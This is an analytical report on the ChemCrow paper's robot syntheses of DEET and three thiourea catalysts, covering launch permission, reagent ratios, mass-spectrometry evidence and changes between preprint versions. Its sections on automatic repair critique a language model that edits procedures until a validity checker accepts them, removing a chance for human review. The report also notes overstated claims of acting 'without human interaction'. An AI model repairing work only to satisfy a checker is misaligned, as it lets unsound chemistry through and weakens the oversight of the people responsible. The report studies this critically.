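Takemoto's catalyst is a real example of an unusual ratio that remained in the robot's procedure. The reaction needs equal numbers of the two starting molecules, but ChemCrow's plan has 0.3 mmol of one and 0.5 mmol of the other, an excess of two thirds. The procedure that Bran and colleagues report for the robot has far more solvent but the same ratio, 3 mmol to 5 mmol, which suggests that the repair addressed the volume and didn't change the ratio. The excess isn't necessarily a mistake, because chemists often use more of one ingredient to push a reaction to completion. But some of it will remain in the mixture, which matters more when the robot can't purify the product.

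### Did automatic repair make the work safer?

Bran and colleagues write that the robot syntheses show that ChemCrow can adapt procedures, "alleviating lab safety concerns". They don't say which concerns or how the repairs reduced them.

A modest version of the claim is defensible. A robot that runs out of liquid or meets an unsupported instruction halfway through a synthesis may leave a reactive mixture in the reactor for somebody to deal with. Finding the problem beforehand avoids this. Extra solvent can help more directly, because a larger volume of liquid warms less for the same amount of heat. Automation also keeps people away from the chemicals while the reaction runs, but this benefit comes from the robot and would be the same if a chemist had corrected the sequence.

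The objection is that a language model that edits a sequence until the errors disappear has satisfied only the checker's rules. If no rule covers heat, gas or the ratio of ingredients, the model gets no feedback on them. It may even get them wrong while fixing something else, for example by removing slow addition because the equipment doesn't support it.

Repeated repair also makes acceptance a weaker sign of sound chemistry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all predicted procedures are chemically sound, and that the platform accepts 60% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones at the first attempt. Two thirds of the procedures it accepts immediately are sound, so acceptance is a useful sign of sound chemistry even though the platform never checks the chemistry. If a language model then edits every rejected procedure until it passes, without changing whether the chemistry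 is sound, the platform ends up accepting all of them, and only half are sound. Acceptance is still a useful sign that the robot can run a procedure, but it no longer helps identify which procedures are chemically sound.

Real repairs are probably not as neutral as this. Adding a missing solvent can turn an unsound procedure into a sound one, and a model with some knowledge of chemistry may correct other mistakes or introduce new ones. Bran and colleagues could have shown which happened more often by publishing each sequence before and after repair, or by giving the loop plans that the robot could carry out but that a chemist would reject. They report doing neither. They acknowledge in the supplement's discussion of limitations that tools "cannot fully rectify" a language model's flawed reasoning.

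The successful syntheses add little evidence about safety. Bran and colleagues report no accidents in the four runs, but a system that had accidents in half of its runs would still complete four without one about 6% of the time. The reactions were also fairly simple, so they provide even less evidence about how the loop would handle a hazardous one.

Bran and colleagues seem not to have regarded the existing checks as a full review, since both versions of their paper recommend that developers consider "a built-in validation or peer-review system" to make the agent's recommendations more reliable. The preprint also suggests adding safety checks and expert review. The 2024 article drops that suggestion and argues that extensive safeguards "are not currently essential", because ChemCrow poses risks similar to those of using the open-source tools individually. That argument is fair for looking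 up a price or predicting a product, but less convincing for ReactionExecute, which controls a proprietary robot that few people could use and repairs procedures that someone would otherwise have had to correct.

That last difference is the strongest reason to doubt the claim about safety. A chemist who opens a rejected sequence to add solvent will see the other steps and may notice a bad ratio or a missing precaution. The rejection gave someone with the relevant knowledge a reason to read the procedure, although it was never meant as a safety review. Automatic repair removes that reason, and ReactionExecute then prompts a person for permission to start a sequence that has already passed the checks.

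## Who gave permission to start the robot

A person gave permission in at least the two robot sessions whose logs ur-whitelab published, which were for DEET and Takemoto's catalyst. In both, ReactionExecute finished repairing the action sequence, then printed "The reaction is ready to launch. Confirm?" with the options "yes | no". Someone typed "yes", and the program displayed a message that it was starting the synthesis on RoboRXN. This matches the description by Bran and colleagues, in which the tool "requests permission from the user".

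No source names the person who typed "yes" or calls that person a chemist. The logs also don't show whether the person had read the procedure.

### Prompting, permitting, reviewing and correcting

People can take part in a run like this in four ways: prompting ChemCrow, reviewing the procedure, correcting it, and permitting the launch. One person might do all four within a few minutes, but someone who corrects one line may not have looked at the rest of the procedure.

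| Act | Person or group | What the documents record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The user | A typed request at the start of each log |
| Permitting | The user | "Yes" in the DEET and Takemoto logs |
| Permitting | The RXN for Chemistry team | Limited access to the platform for the reported syntheses |
| Reviewing | Operators and expert chemists | A general remark about automated platforms |
| Reviewing | Four expert chemists | Grades for ChemCrow's written answers |
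| Correcting | The user | A typed instruction in the Takemoto log |

The four expert chemists came closest to a documented review. According to the supplement by Bran and colleagues, they graded answers that included plans for three of the robot's four products (DEET, Ricci's catalyst and Takemoto's catalyst). However, they were comparing ChemCrow's answers with GPT-4's, and Bran and colleagues don't connect their grades with any decision to start the robot.

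### A correction typed by hand

The Takemoto session began with the request "Execute the synthesis of Takemoto's organocatalyst", followed by the compound's chemical name. GPT-4 looked up the SMILES string and called the execution tool, which obtained 30 possible routes and selected one. The program then stopped and requested help because the robot did not recognise trans-N,N-dimethylcyclohexane-1,2-diamine, one of the two starting materials.

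The user typed a general rule that if the robot can't find an ingredient, the program should add "(THF)", for the solvent tetrahydrofuran, to the ingredient's name and change the units to millilitres. The robot apparently had the diamine as a solution in THF, listed under a name that included the solvent, and needed a volume to dispense it. The new name seems to have worked, because the program moved on to other problems.

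The rule changed the unit but didn't specify how to convert the number. ChemCrow's published plan has 0.3 mmol of one starting material and 0.5 mmol of the other, and the procedure reported for the robot has 0.3 ml and 0.5 ml of their solutions. The numbers were probably left unchanged, which was correct only because the solutions were 1-molar, so each millilitre contained 1 mmol. (The procedure lists ten times as many millimoles, which doesn't fit these volumes.) With a 0.1-molar solution, the same edit would have delivered a tenth of the planned amount. The user may have known the concentration of the solutions, but nothing in the log indicates that the language model had this information.

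The language model then applied the rule to the other starting material, an isothiocyanate, without asking again. This saved the user some typing, but it also meant the user did not have to consider the second substitution separately. The model raised the volume of THF to at least 15 ml, this time without help.

The user evidently knew how the robot's inventory worked, or was advised by someone who did. The correction also suggests that somebody had prepared for this synthesis. Few laboratories would routinely keep a THF solution of this diamine, so someone on site had probably made one and entered it in the inventory. That person would have known at least one of the ingredients before the user permitted the launch.

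The reported procedures for Schreiner's and Ricci's catalysts use the same isothiocyanate solution, so the naming problem could have arisen in those syntheses too. The public collection has no robot log for either one, and it is unclear whether a person typed the rule again or the program already contained it.

### Two ways to ask the user

GPT-4 can also send the user questions through the Human tool, for example when the next step is unclear. Bran and colleagues add that users can tell the agent to ask for permission before certain tasks, such as launching an experiment on the robot or continuing a data analysis.

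Getting permission through the Human tool depends on the user remembering to tell GPT-4 to ask for it, and on GPT-4 following that instruction. Neither robot request contains such an instruction, and neither log contains a call to the Human tool. Both launch questions came from ReactionExecute, after GPT-4 had handed it the task. The question appears to be a fixed part of that tool's code. If so, GPT-4 could not have skipped it, which makes this arrangement more reliable than depending on an instruction from the user.

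In a figure in the preprint, Bran and colleagues label the Human tool "Human expert", although their text describes it as a link to the user. They may have expected the user to be an expert. ChemCrow has no documented way of checking this, and one of its stated aims is to make chemistry tools easier for non-experts to use. The system therefore has to allow for users who lack the training to judge a procedure.

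The preprint's safety flowchart includes neither form of permission. Its checks are whether a molecule is a controlled chemical and whether it is explosive, after which execution stops or continues. This suggests that Bran and colleagues saw launch permission as part of operating the robot rather than as a safety measure.

### Did "plan and execute" already give consent?

The preprint summarises the session for Schreiner's catalyst in a figure. The request was for a thiourea organocatalyst, and a web search returned Schreiner's catalyst. GPT-4 then looked up its SMILES string, requested a synthesis plan and called the execution tool, which reported a successful synthesis. The figure omits the repairs and the permission step. If this session worked like the two with public logs, the question of whether to start the robot came during the last tool call, after the repairs.

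By then the user had already asked for a physical synthesis. Someone who wanted only a plan could have left out the word "execute", so one could reasonably argue that the user had consented from the start and that the later question was a formality.

When the user asked for an insect repellent, nobody had chosen a molecule. It could have been DEET, picaridin or permethrin, which require different starting materials and have different hazards. The user had not seen any quantities or conditions either. By making the request, the user consented to a type of task, and the launch question was the first opportunity to consent to making a particular compound in a particular way. The difference was smaller for Takemoto's catalyst because the user had named the compound, but the procedure was still unknown.

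The designers of ReactionExecute evidently wanted more than the original request, since they added a confirmation question. Their reason may have been practical, such as stopping a faulty program from wasting chemicals during testing.

### What the user could see before answering

In the DEET session, the user could see the English plan, which mentioned purification, and then the correction that removed this step. An attentive user could have known that the product would be unpurified.

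ReactionExecute did not print the final action sequence, so the separately fetched English plan was only an approximate guide to what the robot would do. In both logs, the program submitted the actions again just before the launch question and printed no correction. It probably sent them unchanged, but the user could not confirm this from the screen.

The screen also displayed a safety result that may have meant very little. GPT-4 had checked both DEET and its two starting materials for explosives, entering DEET's SMILES string and the names of the starting materials as one piece of text. The tool returned "Molecule not known to be explosive." In another of ur-whitelab's logs, the same tool did not accept the SMILES string for nitroglycerin and required a CAS number. The tool may have handled the DEET input properly, or it may have looked up the whole text as a single molecule, found nothing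 and returned the same message. None of the three substances is an explosive.

The user in the Takemoto session had less information. The request was only to execute a synthesis, so GPT-4 never called the planning tool and no English plan appeared. The log shows no safety tool either, although the automatic check for chemical weapons may have run without printing anything. The user could learn the names of both starting materials and the minimum volume of solvent from the corrections, but the temperature, the stirring time and the order of the additions were not on the screen.

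The user could have seen the planned actions elsewhere. For DEET, ReactionExecute printed the reaction's identifier, and someone with access could have used it to fetch the actions through IBM's Python package before answering the launch question. The Takemoto user may have seen a plan in an earlier session. The logs don't record when the answers were typed, so the user might have answered within seconds or after an hour of reading.

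### "Without human interaction"

The preprint's overview figure has the label "Synthesis of DEET without human interaction". This conflicts with the DEET log, in which a person typed a request and later permitted the launch. The 2024 article has a similar phrase, "removing the need for human intervention", but the phrase has a narrower meaning in context.

The article's phrase ends a sentence about correcting invalid actions. In the preprint, Bran and colleagues likewise apply the claim to ActionCleaner, the repair function. On this reading, ChemCrow no longer needs a person to repair the procedure but still needs one to permit the launch. This is consistent with the DEET log, in which the language model removed the purification step by itself and the user only had to type "yes".

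The Takemoto log doesn't fit even the narrower claim, because the user had to supply the rule about ingredient names. However, an unrecognised ingredient is not one of the two faults Bran and colleagues give as examples, and the model corrected the solvent volume by itself in this session. The log may also come from an earlier version of ChemCrow, since the tools in it have different names from those in the DEET log, and a later version might have needed less help. Still, "removing the need" is too strong for the Takemoto session.

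Even if the claim covers only repair, the label in the figure seems to cover the whole synthesis, because it appears with a list that runs from a web search to execution on the robot. Bran and colleagues may have meant that nobody handled the chemicals, or that nobody guided the agent between the request and the launch. Either would be an understandable simplification in a diagram, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody had to approve anything.

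The figure could also describe another run. The reported DEET procedure includes one hour of stirring and an extraction with water, but the logged plan has 24 hours of stirring, and the robot's status display lists no extraction. The logged "yes" may therefore not have started the run that produced the reported sample. A run without a launch question is still unlikely, because both versions of the paper describe the question as part of ReactionExecute. More probably, Bran and colleagues didn't count a one-word confirmation as human interaction.

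The same ambiguity affects the ChemCrow paper's claim that the system "autonomously" ran the syntheses. The word is defensible if it means that software chose the steps and a person could stop the launch, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the system acted without anyone's permission.

### IBM's permission and the remark about expert review

Bran and colleagues write that the RXN for Chemistry team granted limited access "for the sole scope of executing the reported syntheses". This was permission from the platform's owner to a research group. It restricted who could use the robot and for what purpose, but it could not have covered the exact action sequences, because the software produced them during the sessions.

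The IBM team may have known the four products in advance. The words "reported syntheses" suggest this, although Bran and colleagues wrote them after the runs, when they knew which syntheses they would report. If the team approved DEET beforehand, somebody already expected the open-ended request for an insect repellent to lead to DEET. The log weakly supports this, since the platform did not flag either ingredient. But diethylamine and 3-methylbenzoyl chloride might have been in stock for other work, or the tool might have selected a route that used available chemicals.

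The remark by Bran and colleagues about heavy review and control covers "any automated chemical platform", which literally includes RoboRXN, but it appears in a discussion of risks and has no citation. The remark makes it somewhat more likely that IBM staff supervised the robot, which one would expect anyway in a laboratory that handles flammable solvents, but it is poor evidence that anyone read these four procedures before the launches.

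The remark also fits awkwardly with the article's praise for automatic repair, which removes one of the occasions for such a review.

### Who could have typed "yes"?

IBM had restricted access to the robot, so the person who gave permission probably belonged to a small group. The paper's six authors are the obvious candidates. The archived log collection lists Andres Bran and Sam Cox as its creators, but they could have published sessions that someone else ran. The user in the Takemoto session knew about the robot's inventory, which suggests that they worked with IBM's team or had help from it. The two authors with IBM affiliations fit that description, but an author at a university could have learned the naming rule from them.

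The launch question did not identify the person answering. Each notebook (a document combining program code with its output) begins by loading settings from a file, a common way to store account keys. If the keys for IBM's platform were in that file, anyone at the computer could have typed "yes".

The person who gave permission may well have been a chemist, given the authors' line of work. But the descriptions of the robot runs refer only to "the user", whereas the preprint's figure about the new light-absorbing molecule labels the person who set that task a "Human chemist". This may only be a labelling choice by Bran and colleagues, so it doesn't show that the robot's user lacked chemical training.

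### What a yes, a careful reading or a refusal could have caught

A user who read only the launch question could still have prevented some mistakes. They could have said no if they had started the program by accident, knew that a colleague needed the robot, or noticed that the web search had chosen the wrong compound.

The logs provide little evidence about how selective users were. Both recorded answers are "yes", but someone who refused half of all launches would still answer "yes" twice in a row a quarter of the time. Researchers also have little reason to publish a session that ended with "no". Bran and colleagues don't describe what happens after a refusal. Presumably the robot stays idle and GPT-4 receives a message. GPT-4 might then call the tool again, and the user would have to refuse again.

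A chemist who read the DEET plan carefully could have noticed the missing solvent and the impossible product mass. Given the final action sequence, the chemist could also have checked whether the repairs had changed the order of addition or removed a precaution. For Takemoto's catalyst, the chemist could have tested the user's rule about units by comparing the volumes with the concentrations of the solutions. But reading could not have revealed that a bottle was empty or mislabeled.

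An operator in the laboratory could have noticed those problems, as well as a leak or a ventilation fault, and could have refused to leave a reaction running overnight. The synthesis of Ricci's catalyst gave an operator a particularly clear chance to refuse, because the procedure begins with a glass ampoule containing 223.8 mg of a solid. Someone probably had to weigh the solid and put the ampoule in place. Whatever the user typed, the synthesis could not have worked without the ampoule.

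An operator who only prepared the ingredients might not have known the temperature or the other steps, and would have needed to see the procedure to object on chemical grounds. Neither log shows a pause for an operator's approval between the user's "yes" and the start of the synthesis. To block a run, an operator would probably have had to withhold materials or disable the robot beforehand, or stop the robot after it had started. Bran and colleagues don't report any operator doing this.

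ReactionExecute had already fetched the final action sequence before it asked the launch question. With a small change to the program, it could have printed that sequence above the question and marked every change from the original plan.

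## What was done in the reactor and what the measurements show

Each of the four syntheses took place in a 100 ml stainless-steel reactor, and the supplement by Bran and colleagues gives a short procedure for each. All four begin with three cycles of pumping the air out of the reactor and refilling it with nitrogen, which keeps out moisture that can destroy the more reactive ingredients. As is usual in chemistry, the procedures don't identify who or what carried out each step, so a reader often can't tell whether the robot or a person did it.

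In the table, "isothiocyanate" means 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl isothiocyanate, an ingredient of all three catalysts. The supplement describes every solution as 1-molar (1 mmol per millilitre).

| Product | Added to the reactor, in order | Stirring | Work-up | Expected mass | Found mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | 0.3 ml diethylamine and 15 ml dichloromethane; 3.2 ml 3-methylbenzoyl chloride solution in dichloromethane | 60 min at 25 °C | Extraction with 15 ml water and 10 ml dichloromethane | 192 | 192.14 |
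| Schreiner's catalyst | 0.4 ml isothiocyanate solution and 0.3 ml 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)aniline solution, both in THF; 14.3 ml THF | 1 h at 60 °C | None | 501 | 501.02 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 0.3 ml trans-N,N-dimethylcyclohexane-1,2-diamine solution in THF; 14.7 ml THF; 0.5 ml isothiocyanate solution in THF | 24 h at 25 °C | None | 413 | 413.14 |
| Ricci's catalyst | 223.8 mg (1R,2S)-1-amino-2-indanol in a glass ampoule; 15 ml THF; 1.5 ml isothiocyanate solution in THF | 24 h at 25 °C | None | 421 | 421.08 |

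The three catalysts form by the same reaction. The nitrogen atom of an amine bonds to the central carbon atom of the isothiocyanate, and the product keeps every atom of both molecules. DEET forms when diethylamine replaces the chlorine atom in 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, which releases hydrogen chloride.

The higher temperature for Schreiner's catalyst makes chemical sense because its amine is much less reactive than those used for the other two catalysts. The amine's ring has two trifluoromethyl groups, which draw electrons away from the nitrogen atom. One hour is still rather short for such an unreactive amine in so much solvent, so a low yield seems most likely.

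For the final analysis, 0.3 ml of each mixture went into an HPLC/MS instrument, which separates the components of a liquid and then measures their masses. For the catalysts, this was about 2% of the liquid in the reactor. Bran and colleagues don't report what happened to the rest, and they don't isolate a product from it.

The DEET procedure also uses a different order of addition from the session that ur-whitelab published. In the logged plan, the acid chloride goes in first and diethylamine follows drop by drop, whereas in the reported procedure the diethylamine is already in the reactor when the acid chloride is added. This makes it a little more likely that the log and the reported sample come from different runs.

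The robot's status display in that log lists neither the nitrogen flushing nor the sampling. The robot may perform both as fixed routines around every synthesis, or a person may have done them. Either way, the list of actions that ChemCrow obtained and repaired seems not to have included some of the work.

### The plan and the run for Takemoto's catalyst

Takemoto's catalyst allows the closest comparison between a plan and a reported run, because the supplement by Bran and colleagues contains both.

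| Step | ChemCrow's plan | Reported run |
|---|---|---|
| Add the first starting material | 0.3 mmol | 0.3 ml of solution |
| Add THF | 0.2 ml | 14.7 ml |
| Add the second starting material | 0.5 mmol | 0.5 ml of solution |
| Stir | 24 h at 25 °C | 24 h at 25 °C |
| Concentrate | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Purify | Yes | Not mentioned |

The numbers 0.3 and 0.5 appear in the same order, with the solvent between them, and the stirring conditions are the same. The extra solvent and the missing purification also fit the two faults that Bran and colleagues call typical. So the run probably started from a plan very similar to this one.

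The robot may not have run this exact plan, which comes from the comparison of written answers by ChemCrow and GPT-4. The comparison task and the robot session have separate notebooks in ur-whitelab's collection. In the robot session, ReactionExecute requested its own routes, and the log doesn't give the starting quantities.

The missing concentration step is harder to explain, because the robot evidently had a Concentrate instruction, which appears in the status display for DEET. The Takemoto log also contains no record of a purification step being deleted. The predicted procedure in that session may never have included purification, or the program may have deleted the step without printing a message. The robot may also have concentrated the mixture after the sampling, with Bran and colleagues describing only the steps that led to the measurement.

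The log ends with the message that the synthesis is starting. Unlike the DEET log, it contains no status display or completion message, so the mass measurement is the only published evidence that the robot finished this synthesis.

### A probable minimum of 15 ml

The four reactions used 15.0 to 18.5 ml of liquid, a small amount for a 100 ml reactor. The volumes for Schreiner's catalyst add up to 15.0 ml (0.4 + 0.3 + 14.3). For Takemoto's catalyst, the diamine solution and the THF also make 15.0 ml, and the isothiocyanate solution brings the total to 15.5 ml. The total is 16.5 ml for Ricci's catalyst and 18.5 ml for DEET before the extraction.

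The robot very probably had a minimum fill of 15 ml, at least for stirring. Two sums of exactly 15.0 ml are unlikely to be a coincidence, and in the Takemoto log the language model corrects the procedure by increasing the THF "to at least 15 ml". This is an inference, because IBM Research's account of RoboRXN gives neither the reactor's size nor a minimum volume. The model might also have picked 15 ml as a convenient number above some lower limit, but "at least" sounds more like a figure from the platform's error message.

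Only 14.3 ml of THF was added separately in one synthesis and 14.7 ml in another. If the reported volumes are right, the rule must apply to all the liquid in the reactor, or at least include the THF in the stock solutions.

Instead of adding solvent, ChemCrow could have reached the minimum by increasing everything 75-fold. This would have kept the planned concentration but required about 3.2 g of the diamine and 10 g of the isothiocyanate. Dilution saved a lot of material but slowed the reaction.

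### Do the quantities add up?

The amounts in millimoles don't always match the volumes next to them. The last column of this table is calculated from the printed volumes, masses and concentrations, and isn't in the supplement.

| Product | Ingredient | Quantity | Printed mmol | Calculated mmol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | Diethylamine | 0.3 ml, undiluted | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| DEET | 3-methylbenzoyl chloride | 3.2 ml, 1-molar | 3.2 | 3.2 |
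| Schreiner's | Isothiocyanate | 0.4 ml, 1-molar | 4 | 0.4 |
| Schreiner's | Aniline | 0.3 ml, 1-molar | 3 | 0.3 |
| Takemoto's | Diamine | 0.3 ml, 1-molar | 3 | 0.3 |
| Takemoto's | Isothiocyanate | 0.5 ml, 1-molar | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ricci's | Aminoindanol | 223.8 mg | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ricci's | Isothiocyanate | 1.5 ml, 1-molar | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For Schreiner's and Takemoto's catalysts, the printed amounts are ten times too high. A stronger stock solution can't explain this, because even the pure liquid isothiocyanate contains only about 5.5 mmol per millilitre, so 0.5 ml can't hold 5 mmol. The volumes are probably right, because they add up to exactly 15.0 ml. The error is most likely a slip in the write-up, and the robot probably used 0.3 to 0.5 mmol of each ingredient. That would yield at most about 150 mg of Schreiner's catalyst and 124 mg of Takemoto's.

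The error for DEET looks different. Diethylamine is less dense than water, so 0.3 ml weighs about 0.21 g, which is 2.9 mmol. The printed 4.1 mmol would be correct if diethylamine were as dense as water. Two of ChemCrow's early plans contained the same density, so the figure may have come from a default value. If so, the mistake may have affected the synthesis itself, because anyone relying on the calculation would have thought the reactor contained 40% more diethylamine than it did.

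The shortage would matter because the procedure doesn't list an added base. Each molecule of diethylamine that reacts releases one molecule of hydrogen chloride, which binds to another molecule of diethylamine and stops it from reacting, so roughly half the amine can't form DEET. Chemists usually deal with this by adding another base or using at least twice as much amine as acid chloride. With 2.9 mmol of diethylamine, the reaction could make only about 1.45 mmol of DEET, or 277 mg, which is 45% of what the acid chloride would allow. The printed 4.1 mmol would raise this to only 64%.

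Ricci's catalyst is the only one of the four compounds whose figures agree throughout. Its two ingredients are in the exact one-to-one ratio the reaction requires and could produce up to 631 mg of the catalyst.

The procedure for the light-absorbing molecule supports the idea that some errors arose in the write-up. It lists 123 mg of sodium carbonate as 1.63 mmol, although that mass is 1.16 mmol. The October 2023 preprint by Bran and colleagues already has the same figures for all these syntheses, and the journal published the authors' supplement unedited. But a printed procedure can't establish what happened in the reactor. The robot's record of dispensed volumes would show whether, for example, it added only 0.3 ml of diethylamine.

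### What a mass peak establishes

The instrument gives each molecule an electric charge, in this case by attaching a proton, and measures its mass-to-charge ratio (m/z). With a single charge, this ratio equals the mass of the molecule plus the proton. DEET has a mass of 191.13 and the proton adds 1.01, so the peak should appear at 192.14, the value Bran and colleagues report.

The decimals are useful because different sets of atoms can have nearly the same mass. A molecule with the formula C₁₁H₁₃NO₂ would also have a peak at about 192, at 192.10. The supplement gives the expected masses only as whole numbers, so the table below adds values calculated from the molecular formulas.

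| Product | Molecule alone | Molecule plus proton | Reported as found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | 191.13 | 192.14 | 192.14 |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 500.02 | 501.03 | 501.02 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 413.14 | 414.14 | 413.14 |
| Ricci's catalyst | 420.07 | 421.08 | 421.08 |

The measured and expected masses for DEET, Schreiner's catalyst and Ricci's catalyst agree to within about 0.01. For Takemoto's catalyst, Bran and colleagues give 413 as the expected mass with the proton, which is one unit too low because 413 is the mass without it. The measured value of 413.14 also matches the molecule without the proton.

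An ion with that mass would be a molecule that had lost an electron, which is unusual with electrospray, the charging method used here. More likely, the instrument's software converted the peak to the mass of the neutral molecule, or someone copied the wrong number. The catalyst may well have formed as reported, but the supplement doesn't include the spectrum that would confirm it.

Even a peak at the expected mass leaves some doubt about the structure. Since the catalysts keep all the atoms of their starting materials, a loosely bound pair of unreacted molecules would have the same mass as the product. HPLC normally rules this out by separating the starting materials before they reach the mass detector. Bran and colleagues report when the light-absorbing molecule left the HPLC column, but not when the robot's products did. For Ricci's catalyst, the isothiocyanate could also react with the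 oxygen atom of the aminoindanol instead of the nitrogen atom, giving a product of the same mass. Nitrogen reacts much faster, so chemists would expect the intended product. In both cases, identifying the structure relies partly on knowledge of how such reactions usually go.

A peak also gives very little information about yield. Even at a 1% yield, the diluted sample from the synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst would contain about 19 micromoles of product per litre, and instruments of this type routinely detect less than 1 micromole per litre. The height of a peak doesn't give the yield directly, because some molecules pick up a proton far more easily than others. To measure the yield, a chemist would need to compare the peak with samples of known concentration, or purify the product and weigh it.

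The purity is also unknown, but the reagent quantities set some limits. The synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst used an excess of isothiocyanate, so even a complete reaction would leave about 54 mg of it alongside 124 mg of product. Excluding solvent, the mixture could be at most about 70% catalyst by weight, and the same calculation gives about 85% for Schreiner's catalyst. For DEET, the shortage of amine suggests that only about half of the extracted layer, again excluding solvent, could have been DEET.

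Takemoto's and Ricci's catalysts also need the right handedness to favour one mirror-image product over the other. The mass peak can't show a catalyst's handedness, which depends on the starting materials, because mirror-image molecules have identical masses. The Ricci procedure specifies (1R,2S)-aminoindanol, a single form. The Takemoto procedure names only the trans diamine, which has two mirror-image forms. If the bottle contained an equal mixture of them, the catalyst would also be an equal mixture and would favour neither product overall. Someone who planned to make Takemoto's catalyst would probably have bought the right form. An HPLC column that separates mirror-image molecules could have confirmed this.

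In the 2024 article, Bran and colleagues write that the syntheses "yielded the anticipated compounds successfully". The measurements are good evidence that DEET and the catalysts of Schreiner and Ricci were present in the samples, and somewhat weaker evidence for Takemoto's. They can't show whether the robot made useful amounts. Bran and colleagues don't report testing whether any of the three catalysts sped up a reaction, although the user's prompt that led to Schreiner's catalyst had asked for one that would.

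### The compound made in flasks

The evidence for the chromophore, the light-absorbing molecule, is much stronger. Its synthesis took two reactions, one at 90 °C for 2 hours and 20 minutes and one at boiling point for 4 hours. Each reaction was followed by extraction, drying and purification on a silica column. The products were then analysed by HPLC/MS and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which can show how many hydrogen atoms are in each type of position in a molecule.

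The NMR signals for the intermediate product account for 9, 1, 1, 1 and 3 hydrogen atoms, a total of 15. The signals for the chromophore account for 13, 1, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 23. Both totals match the intended molecules, and the positions of the signals also give information about the structure.

Bran and colleagues don't state a yield here either, but they used 60.1 mg of the purified intermediate in the second reaction. The first reaction could have produced at most 254 mg, so its yield was at least 24% if the 60.1 mg all came from one batch. The yields of the robot's products can't be estimated this way, because nobody reports having isolated or weighed them.

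The user wanted a molecule that absorbs light most strongly at 369 nanometres, and the chromophore's measured peak was at 336. The difference of 33 nanometres was close to the typical error of 37 that ChemCrow reported for its prediction model.

The difference in effort is reasonable because claiming to have discovered a new molecule requires thorough evidence of its structure, while a quick mass measurement is a common first check for a known compound.

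### Who filled the bottles and the ampoule?

A person most likely made the stock solutions before the runs. The four procedures needed at least four: the acid chloride in dichloromethane, and the isothiocyanate, the aniline and the diamine in THF. Preparing 10 ml of the isothiocyanate solution would mean weighing out 2.7 g of the compound, dissolving it in dry THF and bringing the volume to exactly 10 ml. Some laboratory robots can do this themselves, but no step for it appears in the supplement or the two published robot logs. IBM Research describes RoboRXN as making molecules "with as little human intervention as possible" but doesn't explain who supplies the ingredients.

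The ampoule for Ricci's catalyst needed more specific preparation and had to be in the reactor before the reaction began. When the reaction began, rising pressure broke the glass and released the aminoindanol.

The stated mass of 223.8 mg equals 1.5 mmol to the nearest tenth of a milligram. People weighing powder by hand rarely get that close to a target, so the figure is probably the calculated mass, and the ampoule may have contained slightly more or less.

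The amount in the ampoule also had to match the 1.5 ml of isothiocyanate solution. Either somebody knew the planned quantities before filling the ampoule, or ChemCrow's plan was adjusted to fit an existing ampoule. Either would require some coordination between the person preparing the laboratory and whoever or whatever set the quantities. This may be why the figures for Ricci's catalyst are the most consistent of the four.

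None of this preparation would show up in the mass measurements. If the diamine solution had been only half as strong as its label, the robot would have dispensed the correct volume and made at most half the expected amount of catalyst, but the peak would have appeared at the same mass. The isothiocyanate solution went into all three catalysts, possibly from the same bottle, so a problem with it could have affected all of them. Moisture could also have weakened it between runs.

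## What the public record shows and what it leaves out

A mid-June 2023 version of the ChemCrow preprint reported the robot syntheses. A few days later, the authors replaced it with a version in which ChemCrow had only planned the syntheses. The October version again reported that the robot had carried them out.

### How the claim changed between versions

| Version | Number of tools | What ChemCrow did with the four syntheses |
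|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 13 | No robot run reported |
| About 16 June 2023 | 18 | "Planned and executed" |
| 21 June 2023 | 17 | "Planned" |
| 2 October 2023 | 18 | "Planned and executed" |
| 8 May 2024 (journal) | 18 | "Planned and executed" |

The date of 16 June is inferred from the file's timestamp. The reference list supports this date because it includes the paper on Orca, a language model that Microsoft researchers introduced in early June 2023. This version already describes the permission step and lists the two co-authors from IBM. Its procedures and measured masses match those in the journal's supplement.

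It is unclear why the robot disappeared from the 21 June version. The syntheses are unlikely to have gone wrong. Repeating them over the summer would probably have changed at least one of the four masses in the second decimal place, and none changed. The log of the DEET session also seems to date from 19 May, almost a month before the first claim.

More likely, Bran and colleagues had posted the results before IBM cleared them for publication, or they decided to hold them back for a journal. The collaboration was probably no secret, since they named the two IBM researchers in an abstract for the Swiss Chemical Society's 2023 fall meeting. The tool count is consistent with ReactionExecute simply being deleted, since that would reduce 18 tools to 17, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the methods section of the 18-tool version describes 19.

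The version of the preprint that was current in August 2023 included no robot syntheses. A citation of "the ChemCrow preprint" from that year is therefore ambiguous unless it includes a version number or a date.

The April version of the paper describes no tool for starting a robot, but all four syntheses were finished by the middle of June. Unless the team had begun before April, it built ReactionExecute and ran the reactions in about two months. That pace may partly explain why the record is uneven.

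### What the journal article changed

In the 2024 article, Bran and colleagues added a concession missing from the June version, that someone with access could have used the tools individually "with likely the same result". The paper was presumably in peer review in the months before publication, so a reviewer may have asked for this sentence. If the concession is right, the four samples are mainly evidence about IBM's prediction models and robot.

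The article also makes weaker claims about the agent's reasoning. In June, Bran and colleagues wrote that human graders scored ChemCrow's answers highly and preferred them on all three measures (correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task). In 2024, they wrote that ChemCrow and GPT-4 performed similarly in quality of reasoning, as one would expect when ChemCrow relies on GPT-4 to reason. They added that they had told ChemCrow to favour tools over its own knowledge in all their experiments. GPT-4 therefore called tools partly because of that instruction.

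The wording about repair, by contrast, became slightly stronger. The June version states that the repair function "does not require human intervention". The article states that ChemCrow repairs a procedure until it is valid, "thereby removing the need for human intervention", which presents the absence of people as something the system achieved.

The two versions quote different requests for Schreiner's catalyst. The June wording is "Find and synthesize a thiourea organocatalyst, which accelerates a Diels-Alder reaction", while the article gives a longer request for ChemCrow to "plan and execute a synthesis". Both versions report the same measured mass, so they presumably describe the same sample, and at most one of the requests can be the exact text that led to it.

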